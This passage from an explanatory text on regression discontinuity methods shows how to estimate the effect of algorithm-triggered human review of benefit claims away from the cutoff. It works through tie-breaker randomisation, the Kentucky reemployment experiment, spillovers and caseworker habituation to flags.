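This assumption resembles the "common trends" assumption in comparisons over time. The offices can have different error rates as long as the gap between them stays constant as scores rise. The analyst can check the gap below 70, but it might still change above that score. If the eastern error rate without review would have been five points lower at 75, the effect there is only four points. The method also stops working at 80, because both offices review everything scored 80 or higher.

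Comparing the jumps at the two cutoffs doesn't show whether review works better at higher scores. If errors fall by six points at 70 in the east and by nine at 80 in the west, the western office may have better reviewers. Cattaneo and colleagues point out that the data don't show the effect at one office's cutoff for cases that belong to the other. Wikipedia's three cutoffs apply to the same edits, but each triggers a different flag, so they don't show how the effect of any one flag changes with the score.

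A rule with several conditions allows more comparisons. Suppose the agency reviews a claim only if it scores at least 70 and asks for at least €500 a month. A claim that scores 95 is then reviewed if it asks for €510 but not if it asks for €490. Comparing such claims gives an estimate of the effect of review at a score of 95, but only for claims of about €500 a month.

Narita and Yata combine all such comparisons. The analyst makes small random changes to a claim's inputs, runs the algorithm again, and repeats this many times. Narita and Yata call the share of these altered versions that go to review the "approximate propensity score". For a €510 claim, it might be 60%. The analyst then discards claims with a score of 0% or 100% and compares reviewed with unreviewed claims among the rest, adjusting for the score.

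The result is an average over all the claims near any part of the rule's boundary. The analyst needs access to the algorithm to run it on altered inputs. But for a claim that scores 95 and asks for €2,000, every slightly altered version still goes to review, and Narita and Yata prove that the data alone can't identify the effect of the recommendation across a group of such cases.

### Noise in the score and differences among claims

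Random errors in a score can also provide comparisons away from the cutoff. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Eckles, Ignatiadis, Wager and Wu, 2020) explicitly models how chance puts similar cases on different sides of the cutoff. The analyst treats each recorded score as a true value plus noise whose distribution is known, for example from measuring the same cases twice.

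Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of two points. A claim with a true value of 68 then has a 16% chance of scoring 70 or more, and a claim with a true value of 74 has about a 2% chance of scoring below 70. Both kinds of claim appear on both sides of the cutoff, so the analyst can estimate the effect of review for them as well as for claims at exactly 70. But a claim with a true value of 80 almost never scores below 70, so the method can't estimate the effect for such claims. The agency would also need to know how large the noise is, which it could estimate by having two clerks independently enter the same sample of claims and comparing the scores. The result would be misleading if clerks made more mistakes on the claims most likely to be invalid.

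Even at the cutoff, the effect on compliers may not apply to other claims. Bertanha and Imbens proposed testing this by comparing compliers with always-takers, which staff review regardless of the cutoff, and never-takers, which staff never review. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 14% of compliers had errors after review, compared with 20% of always-takers. Without review, 20% of compliers had errors, compared with 5% of never-takers. Both differences are large, so there is no reason to expect a six-point effect in the other groups. If both had been close to zero, the agency could have extended the estimate to those groups with more confidence.

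### Randomising review over a range of scores

An agency that controls its own rule can avoid most of these assumptions by choosing at random which claims to review within a band of scores. It might automatically pay every claim scoring below 60, review every claim above 85, and review a random half of those in between. Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. According to *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018), Nebraska used one to study financial aid. The highest-ranked students all received aid, the lowest-ranked received none, and aid was assigned at random among those in the middle.

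The band contains both reviewed and unreviewed claims at every score, so the agency can see directly whether the effect rises or falls with the score. Kluger and Owen (2021) compare this design with an ordinary cutoff and find clear statistical gains when the aim is to estimate an average effect or the effect at more than one score. They prove that even for the effect at a single score, the ordinary cutoff needs about 2.8 times as many cases for the same precision. Wider bands give more precise estimates.

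The drawback is that some claims the agency would normally check go unreviewed. To measure the average effect over all 10,000 claims, the agency would have to randomise review for scores from 70 to 100. If it left 2,000 of the claims unreviewed, and about a fifth of claimants fell into arrears, the 95% interval for the effect on arrears would extend about two percentage points either side of the estimate. Based on the first table, skipping those reviews would lead to between 60 and 180 more wrong decisions. An agency that won't accept this for its riskiest claims can stop the band at 85, but it would still have to guess the effect of review at higher scores.

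### A check against an experiment

Employment offices in Kentucky once randomised in this way, though only to break ties. Under the US Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services programme, a statistical model predicts which unemployed people are likely to use up their benefits. Those with high scores must attend services such as job-search workshops or training. The rule resembles a mandatory review, but it places a demand on the claimant.

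*Empirical Tests of the Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Cook and Wong) reports that each office ranked its new claimants by score every week and worked down the list until it ran out of programme places. If several claimants tied for the last places, random numbers decided who had to attend. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective Than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2003) compared the tied claimants who had to attend with those who did not, and estimated that the programme shortened the time on benefits by about 2.2 weeks and reduced payments by about $143 per person.

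Black, Galdo and Smith later tested the cutoff method against the experiment. They estimated the effect by comparing claimants above and below each office's cutoff, without using the random draws, and then compared their estimates with the experimental results. Cook and Wong judge the two sets of results to be similar. They consider this the strongest of the three such tests they found because the random draws took place exactly at the cutoff, so both methods estimated the effect for the same kind of claimant.

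Later tests support the method on average. *The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design* combines 15 comparisons of regression discontinuity and experimental results, and estimates an average bias of less than 0.01 standard deviations. Individual estimates varied much more, so the small average offers only limited reassurance about any one study. These tests mainly show that the method can estimate the effect correctly near the cutoff, and they don't justify applying that estimate to people farther away.

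The Kentucky experiment provides some evidence on that point. The last places fell at different scores in different offices and weeks, so the random draws covered a range of scores. Black and colleagues found no evidence that the people with the longest predicted time on benefits, whom the programme gave priority, gained more from it. A model can predict well who will have trouble without predicting well whom the programme will help, so an agency could make a large mistake by assuming that the effect rises with the score.

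In the experiment, people tended to leave benefits when they learned that they had to attend, rather than when they received the services. If the agency extended the programme to people further down the list without telling them in advance, the estimated effect might not apply to them at all.

### When reviewing one claim affects another

All the methods so far assume that what happens to one claim doesn't depend on whether other claims fall above the cutoff. Cook and Wong describe a study of PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, that shows how this assumption can fail. The programme chose villages at random and gave benefits only to families in those villages who were below a poverty cutoff. By the first follow-up, eligible families were sending more of their children to school than similar families in villages without the programme. The comparison at the cutoff showed no significant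 effect.

Buddelmeyer and Skoufias suspected that families just above the cutoff had also started sending their children to school, perhaps because their neighbours did or because they hoped to qualify later. This would have made the two sides of the cutoff look alike even though the programme was working. Comparisons with families in the other villages supported this explanation, and the discrepancy had disappeared by the second follow-up.

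The bias can easily go the other way when the same caseworkers decide flagged and unflagged claims, since they may rush the unflagged ones. Suppose flags change their error rates like this:

| Error rate near a score of 70 | Before flags | After flags |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the cutoff | 17% | 19% |
| Just above the cutoff | 17% | 14% |

Of the five-percentage-point jump at the cutoff, three points come from flagged claims improving and two from unflagged claims getting worse. If these changes are the same at all scores, and the agency has 10,000 flagged claims and 20,000 unflagged ones, the flags prevent 300 errors and cause 400. A cutoff study would then show a five-point benefit even though the flags added 100 errors overall.

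The agency could not detect this using only data from after the change. It needs error rates from before it introduced the flags, or from offices that don't use them, just as the Mexican researchers needed other villages. Choosing at random which offices get flags would be best, provided that caseworkers in one office don't handle claims for another.

Workload also makes it harder to predict what happens when the agency moves the cutoff. Suppose its reviewers have 5,000 hours a year, or 30 minutes for each of 10,000 claims, and that review prevents six errors per 100 claims at every score. Lowering the cutoff to 64 would add 2,000 claims and prevent another 120 errors if reviews remained as effective. But each review would last only 25 minutes. If this reduced the effect to 4.8 errors per 100 claims, review would prevent 576 errors instead of 600. The agency would be worse off if the shorter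 reviews prevented fewer than five errors per 100 claims.

Dong and Lewbel call the assumption that rules this out local policy invariance. Let $S(x,c)$ be the effect of review on claims that score $x$ when the cutoff is $c$. Moving the cutoff changes the effect at the cutoff in two ways:

$$\frac{d}{dc}S(c,c)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial c}$$

The first part arises because different claims are at the new cutoff, and the analyst can estimate it from the two slopes at 70. The second is the change in the effect on any given claim that results from the agency reviewing more or fewer claims. Local policy invariance is the assumption that this second part is zero. It is plausible for the Massachusetts scholarship, since a slightly lower threshold would hardly change how students see public colleges. Dong and Lewbel think it might fail for summer school, where admitting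 more pupils could mean larger classes. It could fail for human review for a similar reason, since reviewers with a fixed number of hours would have less time for each claim if the agency reviewed more of them.

The agency could keep reviews at 30 minutes by hiring more people as it lowers the cutoff, though new reviewers might not be as good at first. More staff might also do more good than a better cutoff. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that institutions often use risk prediction to ration scarce resources when expanding those resources might serve their goals better.

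### When reviewers get used to the algorithm

An estimate may also stop applying because reviewers' behaviour changes over time. People who see an algorithm make early mistakes may rely on it less later. Others may gradually stop checking its recommendations, or become so used to alerts that they ignore them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

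They define four effects that separate what an algorithm does at first from what it does over time. Suppose caseworkers have these error rates on similar claims at the end of a year:

| Caseworker's experience with flags | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Has never had them | 17% |
| Gets them for the first time | 13% |
| Has had them all year and still does | 15% |
| Has had them all year and now works without them | 19% |

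The immediate effect is the four-point fall in the error rate when caseworkers first get flags. The habituation effect is the two-point rise as they get used to them. The global effect is the sum of the two, a two-point fall compared with never having had flags. The skilling effect is the difference between the last row and the first. Here caseworkers who lose the flags make errors two points more often than those who never had them, perhaps because they are out of practice at spotting bad claims themselves.

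A cutoff study at the end of that year would find a larger benefit than the agency really gets. All the caseworkers are by then used to flags, so errors might be 15% just above the cutoff and close to 19% just below it. The jump is four points, although flags lowered the error rate by only two compared with a world without them. (Working on an unflagged claim isn't quite the same as losing the flags altogether, because a caseworker may take the missing flag as a sign that the claim is safe.)

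The agency can look for such changes by estimating the jump separately for each quarter after the launch. If the jump grows from three to five points, caseworkers may have learned to use the flags well, or they may have stopped looking carefully at unflagged claims. The error rates on each side of the cutoff help distinguish between these explanations, as long as the claims haven't changed. The agency can also compare caseworkers who joined at different times, though new recruits differ from experienced staff in other ways.

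Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising caseworkers instead of cases. Some caseworkers would see flags throughout the study, some would never see them, and others would start or stop seeing them at random times. The agency could then estimate all four effects, but it would need many caseworkers, and the algorithm would have to stay the same throughout. A trial that randomises cases can't do this, because every caseworker sees both flagged and unflagged cases and carries habits from one to the next. In the Dane County trial, which randomised cases, Imai and colleagues tested whether a printout in one case affected the judge's later decisions. They found no evidence that it did, but acknowledged that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.
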